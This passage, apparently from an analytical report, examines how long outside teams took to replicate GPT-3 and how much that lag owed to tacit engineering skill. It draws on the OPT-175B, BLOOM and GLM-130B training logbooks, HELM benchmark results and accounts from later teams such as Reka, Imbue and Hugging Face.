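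| Evaluation, writing and release | 6 January to 3 May 2022 | 4 months |

The starting date is the least certain. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team had 1,024 chips for three months, and three months before the end of the run is early October. Cottier's figure of 78 days from the start of the project to the finished model would put the start at about 20 October. The training text suggests a similar date. According to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), it included news stories collected up to 28 September 2021, so the team cannot have finished assembling it before then. Planning may have begun earlier, but on this evidence about 70% of the lag had passed before the project was properly under way.

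Once Meta's team started, it worked about as fast as OpenAI had. Cottier estimated that OpenAI took 92 days for the equivalent stages of GPT-3, compared with Meta's 78. The Soviet bomb project, by contrast, took slightly longer than the American one, even though it had a detailed description of the design.

Missing skill could have delayed the project itself in two places. One was the month of preparation, when a bug in the training code spoiled some of the early runs. The other was the final run, which took 62 days although the computing needed only about 33 at the reported speed. Most of the other 29 or so days went to hardware failures, restarts and repeated work. Better engineers might have avoided some of that, but any team would have had some chips fail. Even if Meta's team could have saved all of this time with more skill, the total would be less than two months out of 23.

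Zhang and colleagues also had advantages that a newcomer would lack. They took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper to reduce the risk of an unstable run. Their company, Meta, had already trained a conventional model with 13 billion parameters and one with 1.1 trillion that used only some of them on each token. Susan Zhang, the first author, had worked on scaling up reinforcement learning at OpenAI, according to the announcement of a talk on the project (Fu 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). Reinforcement learning is a different kind of training from GPT-3's, but the job gave her experience with large runs at the company whose model Meta was copying.

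So tacit skill could have mattered a great deal only in the 16 months before the project began. The dates don't show whether Meta's engineers needed that time to practise on other models, in which case skill might explain a large part of the lag, or whether the company had other priorities, in which case skill might explain almost none of it.

Cottier estimated that AI21 Labs, a start-up that had raised a reported $34.5 million, finished its 178-billion-parameter model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, in June 2021, about 12 months after the GPT-3 paper. In that time it had to decide to build the model, find the chips, write or adapt the software and learn whatever it did not already know. This suggests a rough upper limit of about a year for a small company with money and good engineers to learn to complete a run of this size. The learning probably took less time, since some of the year went on other things.

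Meta completed the training run for OPT-175B, but Cottier later doubted that the model should count as a successful replication, because evidence had emerged that it was less capable than GPT-3. If that is right, a shortage of skill may have hurt the model's quality more than it delayed its completion.

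## Whether the GPT-3 copies were as good as the original

Meta's 23-month lag is the time it took to replicate GPT-3 only if OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3. If OPT-175B was worse, Meta may still have lacked some of OpenAI's know-how when it published the model.

Training the copies took about as much computation as training GPT-3, or more. At six operations per parameter per token, OPT-175B took 3.15 × 10^23 operations, the same as GPT-3. Tsinghua's GLM-130B took 3.12 × 10^23, and BigScience's BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10^23. If these models were worse than GPT-3, the cause must lie in their data, their methods, or their makers' skill or aims. Aims matter because Tsinghua devoted half of GLM-130B's training to Chinese, and BigScience built BLOOM to handle many languages.

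### Meta's own comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 standard language tasks. They used OpenAI's prompts, rebuilt its test procedure as best they could, and compared their results mainly with the scores OpenAI had published in 2020. In the zero-shot test, where the model gets no worked examples, OPT's average across 14 of the tasks followed GPT-3's closely. Zhang and colleagues left out the other two because GPT-3 seemed to have an advantage on one and OPT on the other.

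OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On three more, both companies' models gave erratic results, probably because the tests were so small; one had only 56 questions.

The OPT paper is inconsistent about how OPT compared with GPT-3 when the prompt included worked examples. The chart caption says that OPT lags behind GPT-3, while the main text says that the two perform similarly on average. This matters because learning from a few examples in the prompt was the ability that OpenAI highlighted in the title of its GPT-3 paper.

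Some of the differences came from the testing itself. On one reading-comprehension task, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when they ran OpenAI's own model through the company's paid service.

### The same test for everyone

A research group at Stanford removed that problem by testing all the models itself. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gave 30 models the same prompts, with five worked examples each, on 16 core tasks in English. Until then, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of those tasks.

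HELM ranks 28 of the models by how often each was more accurate than the others. The table shows the top three and the models most relevant to GPT-3. "Davinci" is OpenAI's name for the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on its paid service.

| Accuracy rank | Model | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text-davinci-002 (OpenAI's later version) | 2022 | – |
| 2 | Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 17 |
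| 3 | Anthropic-LM | December 2021 | 19 |
| 4 | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |
| 6 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | 15 |
| 7 | davinci (original GPT-3) | May 2020 | 0 |
| 8 | GLM-130B | August 2022 | 27 |
| 10 | BLOOM | July 2022 | 26 |

In the largest test under the same conditions, Meta's copy did slightly better than GPT-3, as did Jurassic-1 Jumbo, from the start-up AI21 Labs. BLOOM ranked low partly because Liang and colleagues tested the models only in English. They attributed its generally weak results to its multilingual training.

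The order of the models in the middle of the table is only a rough guide. All of the top ten won more than 55% of their comparisons, and their order changes from task to task. GLM-130B scored highest of any model at judging whether film reviews were positive, with 95.5%. At spotting toxic comments, BLOOM got about 61% right, davinci no more than 53.2%, and OPT-175B about 50%, the same as guessing.

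The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when the testers had it rate each ending separately and 30.2% when they listed all the endings together as multiple-choice options. The original GPT-3 was unusually sensitive to which worked examples were in its prompt. On one question-answering task, it scored 0.376 with one set of examples and 0.636 with another. Cottier's rule that a replica must score within 2% of the original is hard to apply when the original's score varies this much.

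Tsinghua University's results also depended on the choice of test. The stated aim of *GLM-130B* was to build an open model as good as davinci. According to the *GLM-130B* project page, the model beat davinci by 5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 0.9 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In HELM, it ranked one place below davinci.

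### Two models called GPT-3

Readers of Cottier's study told him that OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in practical use, regardless of its test scores. They had heard this from people who worked with the models and read it in blogs and on social media. Some practitioners preferred the much smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He explained that he had held the nearly finished study for some months and had paid too little attention to new evidence in that time.

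By then, however, the name GPT-3 covered both the original model and later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. One of these, text-davinci-002, won more than 90% of its comparisons with other models in HELM. On a set of artificial reasoning problems written in ordinary language, it scored 65.1%, while the next-best text model, OPT-175B, scored 29.4%. Anyone who compared OPT-175B with the GPT-3 they were using in 2022 may well have been comparing it with one of these later versions.

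One of Cottier's critics raised the possibility that users who complained about the copies were comparing them with a newer GPT-3. Cottier thought this made little difference, because Meta's paper had used the scores from 2020. But that only shows which version Meta had in mind, and the users may still have been thinking of the newer one.

HELM's results don't support the claim that OPT-175B was much worse than the original GPT-3, and they put GPT-NeoX-20B well below both. But most HELM tasks call for short answers, which would hide some of the faults that annoy users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that OPT-175B tends to repeat itself and get stuck in loops, and that it often responds to a direct instruction by writing a conversation that begins with the instruction instead of carrying it out. They regarded these faults as common in such models. Nobody seems to have measured whether they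 were worse in OPT-175B than in davinci, so Cottier may have conceded too much.

No one disputes that OPT-175B performed much worse than text-davinci-002, but the gap is weak evidence about pretraining. Bommasani, Liang and Lee noted in *Language Models are Changing AI* that how OpenAI and Anthropic did their instruction training was not public knowledge. The part of the gap due to instruction training therefore involved undisclosed knowledge, and may also have involved tacit skill.

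### Yang's diagnosis

The researcher Jingfeng Yang offered the most detailed explanation of the copies' weaknesses in a blog post of 12 February 2023, *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* Yang counted a model as a failure if it was about as large as GPT-3 or larger but did not match the performance reported in OpenAI's 2020 paper. By this standard, OPT-175B and BLOOM failed "to some extent", while Google's PaLM, which was not public, succeeded.

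Yang's evidence does not always fit this definition. Yang uses "GPT-3" mainly to mean the later, instruction-trained versions, and argues partly from users' preference for these over the open models. To make the comparison fairer, Yang points out that OPT and BLOOM remained much worse than OpenAI's model even after their makers had trained them on instructions too. But that could equally mean that OpenAI was better at instruction training.

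The causes that Yang proposed are still useful, because they are specific enough to sort by the kind of knowledge that was missing.

Yang began with filtering. OpenAI and Google each trained a classifier, a small program that scores web pages for quality, and used it to discard the worst pages, but Meta and BigScience did not. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper describes OpenAI's procedure, so Yang went too far in complaining that neither OpenAI nor Google had revealed how they prepared their data. OpenAI did withhold the classifier itself and the filtered text, which count as undisclosed knowledge. Deciding how strict to make the filter may also have required tacit knowledge, since Yang warned that a strict filter can make the text less varied.

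Removing duplicates is the closest to a purely published technique. OpenAI named the software and settings in its appendix and reported that this step shrank the data by about 10% on average. Meta used the same general method. Yang thought many duplicates had survived in the text Meta took from EleutherAI's Pile. Zhang and colleagues called the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised others to clean it further, but they did not say how many remained after their own cleaning. Yang also mentioned newer research suggesting that duplicates do less harm than people had thought.

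Differences in the diversity of training data are harder to classify as gaps in knowledge. About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from a broad crawl of the web, whereas BLOOM's data, in Yang's view, leaned too heavily on academic datasets. OpenAI published its proportions, so others could have imitated them, but it did not release the text. BigScience, which developed BLOOM, also had a different goal, and data choices made for that reason do not show a lack of knowledge.

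At Meta, Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile partly because those parts had made small trial models unstable. A team that knew how to keep training stable on messier text might have kept them. If so, a lack of engineering skill would have affected the finished model by limiting its training data.

Yang's discussion of instability offers the most plausible case for tacit skill. Meta's engineers repeatedly changed settings during the run to deal with loss divergences, and Yang suspected that these changes made the model worse. When PaLM's loss jumped, Google's engineers went back about 100 steps, skipped a few hundred batches of text and carried on. Yang attributed their success partly to design choices that made the model more stable to begin with. Google published its method in April 2022, three months after Meta's run ended.

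Yang also suspected the number format. Meta stored numbers in a 16-bit format that cannot hold very large values, while Google and BigScience used one with a wider range. But BigScience kept a processing step that it had added to fix instability in early experiments with the narrower format. Researchers have since found that this step makes a model worse at zero-shot tasks. Nobody on the project seems to have realised that the step was no longer needed, which recalls the electrodes in Collins's laser study.

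But the narrow format alone cannot explain why Meta did worse than OpenAI. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, which, as Yang noted, offered only that format for this kind of training. OpenAI's engineers completed a run of the same size with the same limitation, and their paper does not explain how they dealt with instability. They may have had a trick they kept to themselves, a feel for the problem they could not have written down, or just better luck.

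Meta also departed from the published part of OpenAI's recipe. It set the peak learning rate for its largest model at 0.00012, twice the figure in the GPT-3 paper, and then had to lower the rate during the run to keep the loss under control. Some of its trouble may therefore have come from not following what OpenAI had published. Zhang and colleagues wrote that testing each change made during the run would have required far more computing, so it remains unknown whether the changes harmed the model.

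Training length, the last of Yang's main causes, was public from the start. It cannot explain a gap between OPT-175B and GPT-3, because both trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas PaLM, for which Yang suggested this explanation, trained on 770 billion. OpenAI had 500 billion tokens to draw on, but Meta had only 180 billion, so OPT-175B trained on the average passage about 1.7 times. Meta could have fixed this shortage of prepared data by filtering and collecting more text, which would have taken no unusual skill.

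### Chinchilla, LLaMA and the longer lag

Yang thought the public could probably reproduce GPT-3 after enough attempts, but that even one more run like OPT-175B's was still too expensive. Twelve days later, Meta announced a model that made such a run unnecessary.

In March 2022, DeepMind reported that, for a given amount of training compute, smaller models trained on more text do better. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed its Gopher model, which has four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the two took about the same compute to train, with 5.9 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and OPT-175B were trained on fewer than two. By this measure, GPT-3 was trained on too little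 text for its size, and Meta repeated that mistake with OPT-175B.

In *LLaMA*, announced on 24 February 2023, Azhar, Touvron and colleagues (2023) applied the lesson to smaller models and trained them for even longer relative to their size, using only publicly available data. They reported that their 13-billion-parameter model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10^22 operations, a quarter of what GPT-3 took.

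LLaMA supports Yang's emphasis on longer training and is evidence against the idea that outsiders needed OpenAI's private text. It does not show that filtering was unimportant, since public data needs filtering too. It also does not show that anyone had learned to train a 175-billion-parameter model without trouble, because the largest LLaMA has 65 billion parameters. Meta changed the model size, the data and the length of training all at once, so we cannot tell from LLaMA which of Yang's causes mattered most.

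If LLaMA was the first openly released model to be clearly as good as the original GPT-3, the lag from May 2020 grows from 23 months to 33. This is the time taken to match GPT-3's performance rather than to copy it, since LLaMA has a different design. The 33-month figure also relies on Meta's own comparison with OpenAI's published scores. Critics had distrusted the same sort of evidence for OPT, but LLaMA's margin was wide enough that a model much smaller than GPT-3 scored higher.

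The extra ten months are weak evidence of missing tacit skill. Much of the improvement came from an idea that DeepMind did not publish until 22 months after GPT-3, when OPT-175B had already finished training. Practice may also have helped. Naman Goyal, one of the OPT paper's first three authors, also worked on LLaMA and could have brought with him some of what Meta learned from its first large run. Either the published idea or the added experience could explain a better second attempt.

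Meta released LLaMA 33 months after GPT-3, but it was not that far behind the leaders. "LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" described the 65-billion-parameter version as competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, which were then 11 and 10 months old.

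## Logbooks of the first public training runs

If practice on OPT-175B helped Meta build LLaMA, the records of the earlier run should show what its engineers could have learned. Meta released the engineers' notes from that run to show how much human labour an unstable run takes. A forum post titled *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* describes them as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. BigScience also published chronicles of BLOOM, and Tsinghua published its training notes for GLM-130B.

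### OPT-175B: broken machines and a diverging loss

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips in 124 machines. Over two months, the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues also estimate at least 70 automatic restarts, based on the number of machines removed.

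Loss divergence called for more judgement. Meta did most of its arithmetic in FP16, a 16-bit format that overflows when values get too large and rounds very small values to zero. Many of the numbers in a gradient (the list the program uses to work out how to change each parameter) are small enough to be rounded to zero. The training program therefore multiplies the loss by a scale factor before it computes the gradient, then divides the gradient by the same factor. If a value overflows, the program skips that step and lowers the factor. After a long stretch without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

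When training diverged, the loss typically rose, the scale factor fell sharply towards zero, and the outputs of the model's last layer suddenly grew. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these symptoms tended to occur together, and used them to choose which checkpoint to restart from. They looked for one where the scale factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the last layer's outputs shrank instead of growing without limit. Then they lowered the learning rate and restarted.

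The paper gives a rule for choosing a checkpoint that a programmer could write in a few lines of code, but it gives no such rule for the learning rate. Its chart shows the rates the team used, but a reader cannot work out from it how much to cut the rate after the next divergence.

The engineers tried other remedies too. Early in the run they tightened gradient clipping, which limits how large a gradient can be:

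clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, c ÷ length of gradient)

Lowering the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 made training more stable. The team also replaced their optimiser, AdamW, which keeps running averages for every parameter, with a simpler method that uses only the current gradient, but the loss soon stopped improving, so they switched back. Resetting the loss scale factor fixed only some of the divergences. Installing a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software mid-run reduced the growth of the last layer's activations and made training faster.

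On a programmers' forum, a user called nharada described the logbook as "the true secret sauce", meaning the tricks that nobody publishes. Another reader was struck by how often the team changed methods during the run, and suspected that other laboratories did the same without reporting it. If both are right, much of what outsiders lacked was knowledge that could be written down but had not been published, since Meta could share it by posting a file.

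### How much time the run lost

Meta put the arithmetic in the final run at 4.3 × 10^23 operations, and reported a speed of 147 trillion operations a second on each chip. At that speed the run needed:

4.3 × 10^23 ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10^14) = 2.95 million seconds, or about 34 days

The run took 63 days, including the first and last. By these figures, 29 of those days (46%) added nothing to the finished model.

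The total is higher than the 3.15 × 10^23 operations that the usual rule gives, almost certainly because the chips did part of the work twice. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later, which raises the computation from six operations per parameter per token to eight. That gives 4.2 × 10^23 operations, or 33 days. The calculation also assumes that the reported speed includes the repeated work and that all 992 chips were busy while the run was active.

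The speed is the weakest assumption. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they reached "up to" 147 trillion operations a second, so the average was probably lower. If it was 10% lower, the useful work took 38 days. Susan Zhang has also said that training lasted 56 days, and the published dates do not explain the missing week. If training lasted 56 days at the lower speed, only 18 days were lost.

If the run lost 29 days, all to restarts after hardware failures, each of the roughly 105 restarts took up about six and a half hours. The true figure must be lower, because the team also lost time returning to earlier checkpoints after divergences.

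Part of this was bad luck with hardware. Meta's OPT-175B run had about 12 restarts a week per thousand chips, while BigScience's cluster had 2.5 to 5 chip failures a week per thousand. Meta's much later Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or 3.4 a week per thousand, according to a talk at sam.onl (2026). The three teams counted slightly different events, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Meta's equipment was unusually unreliable in 2021. A more skilled team could have recovered faster, but it would still have had to deal with the faults.

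### BLOOM's failed rehearsal

BigScience had the Jean Zay supercomputer, a public machine near Paris, and a core of more than half a dozen full-time engineers from Hugging Face. Before training BLOOM, the team spent several months on a trial model with 104 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the trial "a complete failure" because the loss kept diverging. But BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* says its purpose was to learn how to deal with instability. The engineers had made the model unusually wide for that reason.

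After a large jump, the training loss sometimes took about 2,000 steps to return to its earlier level, but more often it never did. Sometimes it drifted upwards without a jump. Changing the random seed, which alters the order of the training text among other things, usually only moved the problem to another point in training.

The main change for BLOOM was the number format. The trial used FP16, which can represent 250 × 250 = 62,500 but not 256 × 256 = 65,536. BLOOM used BF16, which has a wider range but is less precise. Engineers at Nvidia and Microsoft, who had trained a 530-billion-parameter model, also advised against FP16. Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft wrote the software BLOOM needed to use BF16.

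Some of the trial's trouble came from its hardware rather than from ignorance. The older chips it ran on did not support BF16, and the team had no access to newer ones until the last moment. The engineers therefore had to practise on a harder problem than the one they later faced.

They made other changes as well. They started BLOOM's parameters from smaller random values, following a formula that the 530-billion-parameter team had used:

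typical size of starting values = √(1 ÷ (3 × width of model))

BLOOM's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.0048, calculated from the model's width of 14,336. A member of the team later judged this to be one of the crucial reasons for the run's stability, while Hugging Face gives most of the credit to the BF16 number format. Because BigScience changed both, nobody can say how much each contributed.

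The two months before the main run were the hardest. Some faults appeared only when the engineers began training on 48 machines. For example, the program would freeze until they changed a setting and split the optimiser's parameters into smaller groups. Meta's team had a similar experience with OPT-175B, judging by the summary of an @Scale talk, which lists as a topic the limits of applying results from small experiments to larger ones. Practising on small models, as EleutherAI's volunteers did, may leave a team unprepared for some of the faults of a large run.

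BLOOM trained from 11 March to 5 July 2022, and Hugging Face describes the run as "surprisingly smooth". The talk at sam.onl lists frequent loss spikes for BLOOM, but that fits the earlier 104-billion-parameter trial better. Usually one person watched the run. One or two chips failed each week. The program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so the average failure destroyed an hour and a half of work, which added up to one to two days over the whole run. The team also lost five to ten hours on several occasions because of full disks or a bug in PyTorch, the software library that the training program used. It had 32 spare chips and had allowed for such delays when it chose the model's size, and it finished on schedule.

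Hugging Face does not give a running speed, so the lost time can't be calculated as it was for OPT-175B. But the dates, the number of chips and the 366 billion tokens reported by BigScience (2022) are enough to calculate how much useful arithmetic each chip did on average, including idle time. The table counts six operations per parameter per token and excludes repeated work.

| Run | Chips | Calendar days | Useful operations | Average per chip (trillions a second) |
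|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 63 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 58 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 117 | 3.86 × 10^23 | 100 |
| GLM-130B | 768 | 59 | 3.12 × 10^23 | 80 |

All three teams used Nvidia's A100, though Tsinghua had the version with half the memory. BigScience got 1.7 times as much useful work out of each chip as Meta did. BigScience cannot also have lost 46% of its time, because its chips would then have had to do useful work at 59% of their theoretical speed whenever they were running, a higher rate than any comparable project had reported.

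BigScience, an open collaboration that had already done a failed practice run, used its chips more productively than one of the world's richest technology companies. That fits the idea that practice matters. But BigScience also had an easier job, because a failure anywhere stops the whole run and it had fewer than half as many chips.

### GLM-130B and a bug that looked like instability

Tsinghua's team first looked for accounts of how others had trained such models, and found little. The university says that the team had "significantly underestimated the technical difficulties" when it first tried in January 2022, and that training at this scale was quite different from training a 10-billion-parameter model. More than 30 preliminary trials failed.

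Tsinghua University's paper on GLM-130B lists the project's problems and fixes month by month. In March 2022 the team could not resume properly from a checkpoint because the program that supplied the text had not saved its place. In April a model diverged after a week of training. The engineers had been adjusting its design to make the arithmetic more stable, but the cause was a software fault in which the parts of the model on different chips used different random seeds. As a result, the program was comparing predictions with the wrong answers. The loss curve alone would not have revealed this fault, and changing the learning rate could not have fixed it.

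Numerical problems remained. Like Meta, Tsinghua used FP16, partly so that the model could run on older chips. In their paper, the Tsinghua engineers attribute much of the training's stability to DeepNorm, a way of keeping the numbers passed between layers from growing too large. But according to the timeline, switching to DeepNorm did not stop the divergence by itself, and training succeeded when the engineers did one step of the attention calculation in a 32-bit format. Someone who read only the paper's main discussion of stability could miss that fix.

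The team also noticed that a jump in the size of the gradient usually came a few steps before a collapse. Most such jumps started in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The cure was a single line of code:

embedding = α × embedding + (1 − α) × fixed copy of embedding

The two terms add up to the original embedding, so the model's predictions do not change. But the program treats the copy as a constant when it computes the gradient, so only a fraction α of the gradient reaches the layer. With α at 0.1, most of the jumps disappeared. Tsinghua spent months investigating the problem, but another team could copy the fix in a minute.

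Tsinghua's final run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022. The loss diverged only three times, all late in training, and further reductions in α helped. The chips did useful work at 32.5% of their theoretical capacity, a rate at which the training would have taken about 46 of the 59 days. This suggests that Tsinghua lost roughly a fifth of its time, less than half the share that Meta lost.

### What the engineers could explain

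The problems in these records fall into four groups: broken hardware, software faults, numerical instability and decisions made under uncertainty. Sorting them this way helps show how much of the skill the records capture.

| Problem | Kind | Remedy | What the records explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing machines (all three runs) | Hardware | Remove the machine and restart | The whole procedure |
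| Freezing on 48 machines (BLOOM) | Software | Change a setting and split the optimiser's groups | The fix, but little about the cause |
| Predictions compared with wrong answers (GLM-130B) | Software | Use matching random seeds | Cause and fix |
| Numbers too large for FP16 (all three runs) | Numerical | BF16, or 32 bits for the vulnerable step | Cause and fix |
| Gradient jumps in the embedding layer (GLM-130B) | Numerical | Shrink the layer's gradient | The fix, but not why the jumps arise |
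| Loss divergence (OPT-175B) | Judgement | Return to a healthy checkpoint and lower the learning rate | Where to restart, but not how far to lower the rate |
| Late jumps in the loss (GLM-130B) | Judgement | Lower the learning rate or skip some text | Only that each is "sometimes useful" |

Hardware failures took up much of the engineers' time, but recovering from them has proved the easiest part of the work to automate. Meta's engineers did this by hand at least 35 times in 2021. In the Llama 3 run, automatic systems handled 99% of the recoveries, according to the talk at sam.onl, which also describes software that replaces bad machines, detects frozen programs and resubmits stopped jobs. The knowledge needed for these recoveries is now largely codified.

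Published guidance now covers software faults too. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches newcomers to make data loading reproducible on every chip and in every run, which would guard against the sort of fault that delayed Tsinghua by a week. An online handbook, ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), collects the public logbooks and calls them one of the best sources on instability and choosing hyperparameters.

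*Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of the ML Engineering handbook, recounts that Google's engineers saw dozens of loss jumps while training PaLM and never found the root cause. They skipped text after the jumps because doing so worked. Tsinghua also found that some loss jumps had no clear cause and that some went away on their own. None of the three records contains a reliable rule for deciding whether to wait for a jump to pass, so engineers still have to use their judgement.

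A written fix may also stop working when the equipment changes. BF16 solved BigScience's overflow problem, but developers have since moved to formats with even fewer bits to save money. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports tests of several of these formats in which every combination eventually became unstable, especially in larger models and longer runs. Teams that use these formats therefore have to relearn some of the earlier lessons.

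### What the engineers left out

People write in a logbook when something goes wrong or when they change something. They have little reason to record what everyone on the shift already knows. Meta's team had experience with earlier large models and took its starting values from Nvidia's published code, so it had settled many decisions before the first entry. A newcomer might get one of them wrong and find nothing about it in the logbook's 114 pages. The laser builders Collins studied left out details in the same way, without meaning to hide anything.

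The entries are also poor evidence of what caused a recovery. If an engineer lowers the learning rate and the loss settles, it might have settled anyway. To find out, the team would have to run the same stretch of training with and without the change, which is expensive on a thousand chips. Some recorded remedies may therefore have had no effect, and a later team that copies them could make its model worse. BigScience did something similar when it kept its extra normalisation step after changing the number format.

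Conversations are even harder to recover. Hugging Face calls the people who shared their expertise the most important part of the technology behind BLOOM, and thanks Nvidia's and Microsoft's engineers for "experiential advice". This sounds like Collins's account of skill passing through personal contact. But the clearest advice Hugging Face reports, to avoid FP16, can be written down in one sentence. The engineers may also have passed on a feel for the work that nobody wrote down, or they may mainly have answered questions that a better manual would have answered.

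None of these records comes from OpenAI, the company the three teams were trying to match. Tsinghua's comparison of how developers kept their models stable lists GPT-3's method as "undisclosed". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's engineers had solved these problems or struggled through them in the same way.

The three runs also came too close together to show how much a logbook helps its readers. In July 2022 Meta AI hoped that its notes would help newcomers to the field, but BLOOM had finished training by then. GLM-130B's final run had begun only three days after Meta released the notes in May, when Tsinghua's engineers had already been through their 30 failed trials.

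## Accounts by later teams outside the largest labs

Unlike the makers of OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, teams that trained models between 2024 and 2026 could read the records of all three runs and download much better software. If they still lost weeks to problems that the records describe, the records may lack something that people can learn only through practice. But the teams may also have ignored the records, or been unable to apply a known fix on their own machines.

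### Unreliable machines

Yi Tay co-led work on Google's PaLM 2 model, according to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, and then left to co-found the start-up Reka. His 2024 blog post *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* describes what surprised him there.

Reka rented several clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of chips. Some needed only minor repairs. Others broke down every few hours because of bad cables or faulty chips, or had storage so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out. Tay could not tell beforehand which kind a provider would deliver, and called this a "hardware lottery".

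At Google he had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the run never failed. He could not recall Google's chips failing much, but said a dedicated hardware team may have shielded him from the failures. If so, colleagues whose work he never saw held some of Google's know-how, and he could not bring it with him. For the same reason, a company that hires one engineer from a leading laboratory may gain less know-how than it expects.

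Tay did bring a sense of which settings were likely to work. A large company would test its choices on models of perhaps 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters before training a bigger one. Reka could not afford that, so its engineers ran a few small trials, changed many things at once and relied on what he called "gut feeling and instinct". He said that they matched GPT-3.5 in less than a year, and that intuition from earlier jobs was probably one of the simplest explanations. None of the other teams credits tacit skill so directly. However, a few lucky guesses could have produced the same result, and Tay had a reason to promote his young company.

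Imbue, another start-up, trained a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 with what it calls a small team. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* is almost entirely about getting 4,088 Nvidia H100 chips, in 511 machines, to work together. About a tenth of the machines failed to start, and about a quarter needed internal cables unplugged and reconnected. The worst fault was in the network that joined the machines. Its control software could not find any of the 320 switches, and when the engineers read through the wiring list, they found that the top level had been designed as eight unconnected networks.

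Once the cluster was running, Imbue expected about 3% of its machines to break each week. Usually the same few broke repeatedly, so the engineers built up a list of machines they trusted. When a job running on 48 machines failed, they ran a small job on each of six groups of eight, then regrouped the machines into eight groups of six and ran the small jobs again. The machine that was in the failing group both times was almost certainly the faulty one.

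Teams using public supercomputers had different problems. Switzerland's 70-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on up to 4,096 chips of Alps, a machine also used by climate scientists and other researchers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes months of faults in storage, networking and drivers. Other users' jobs on the shared storage slowed training unpredictably until the engineers moved the training text to faster disks. They thought they had solved this problem for the 70-billion-parameter model, but it returned when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model processes text faster.

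Slow storage is a problem in nearly all of these accounts. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, it can delay a job before training begins. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, an August lecture, Foreman (2026) explains that loading one standard Python library means opening thousands of small files, and the storage system can't keep up when 50,000 processes do so at once. Argonne's engineers now copy the software to a few machines, which pass it on to others, and can start a job on the whole supercomputer in under 13 minutes.

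### Errors that leave the loss curve looking healthy

Some of the most expensive faults in these accounts were harder to notice than a machine crash, because training continued and the loss fell much as expected.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100 chips. Although Hugging Face had launched the BigScience project that produced BLOOM and had trained several models since, it started the SmolLM3 training run three times.

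Within hours of the first launch, the run slowed sharply, partly because a storage system kept moving the training text elsewhere to save space. After the engineers dealt with that, sudden drops in speed continued. They suspected the hardware, but the drops also occurred on each machine they tried by itself. The drops became milder when they configured the program for a shorter run, which led them to the data loader, the software that feeds in the text. It was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and their trial runs had been too short to reveal the problem.

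The team replaced the data loader with an older one, and the loss became noisier. Someone remembered a shuffling bug from a few years before. The older loader read consecutive passages from the same document, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the text in advance and restarted training.

The most expensive fault appeared about a trillion tokens later. The loss was still falling and the test scores were still rising, but SmolLM3 was doing worse than its smaller predecessor, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, had done at the same point. The team had already tested nearly every change between the two models. One remaining difference was that SmolLM3 was too big for one chip, so the software split each layer across two. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The program had given both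 chips the same random seed, so the two halves of each layer started with matching initial weights. Hugging Face reports that the team found and fixed this within a day of noticing the poor scores, then restarted training from scratch.

Hugging Face's bug was the opposite of the seed fault that Tsinghua's engineers had described in GLM-130B three years earlier. Tsinghua's chips needed matching seeds but had different ones. An engineer who remembered only "use matching seeds" could have caused Hugging Face's bug.

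The playbook also supplies something that Cottier had to guess in his study of GPT-3, the total computing for a project compared with its final run. The main run took 276,480 chip-hours. Trial runs took 115,200, and the restart and debugging took 46,080:

(276,480 + 115,200 + 46,080) ÷ 276,480 ≈ 1.6

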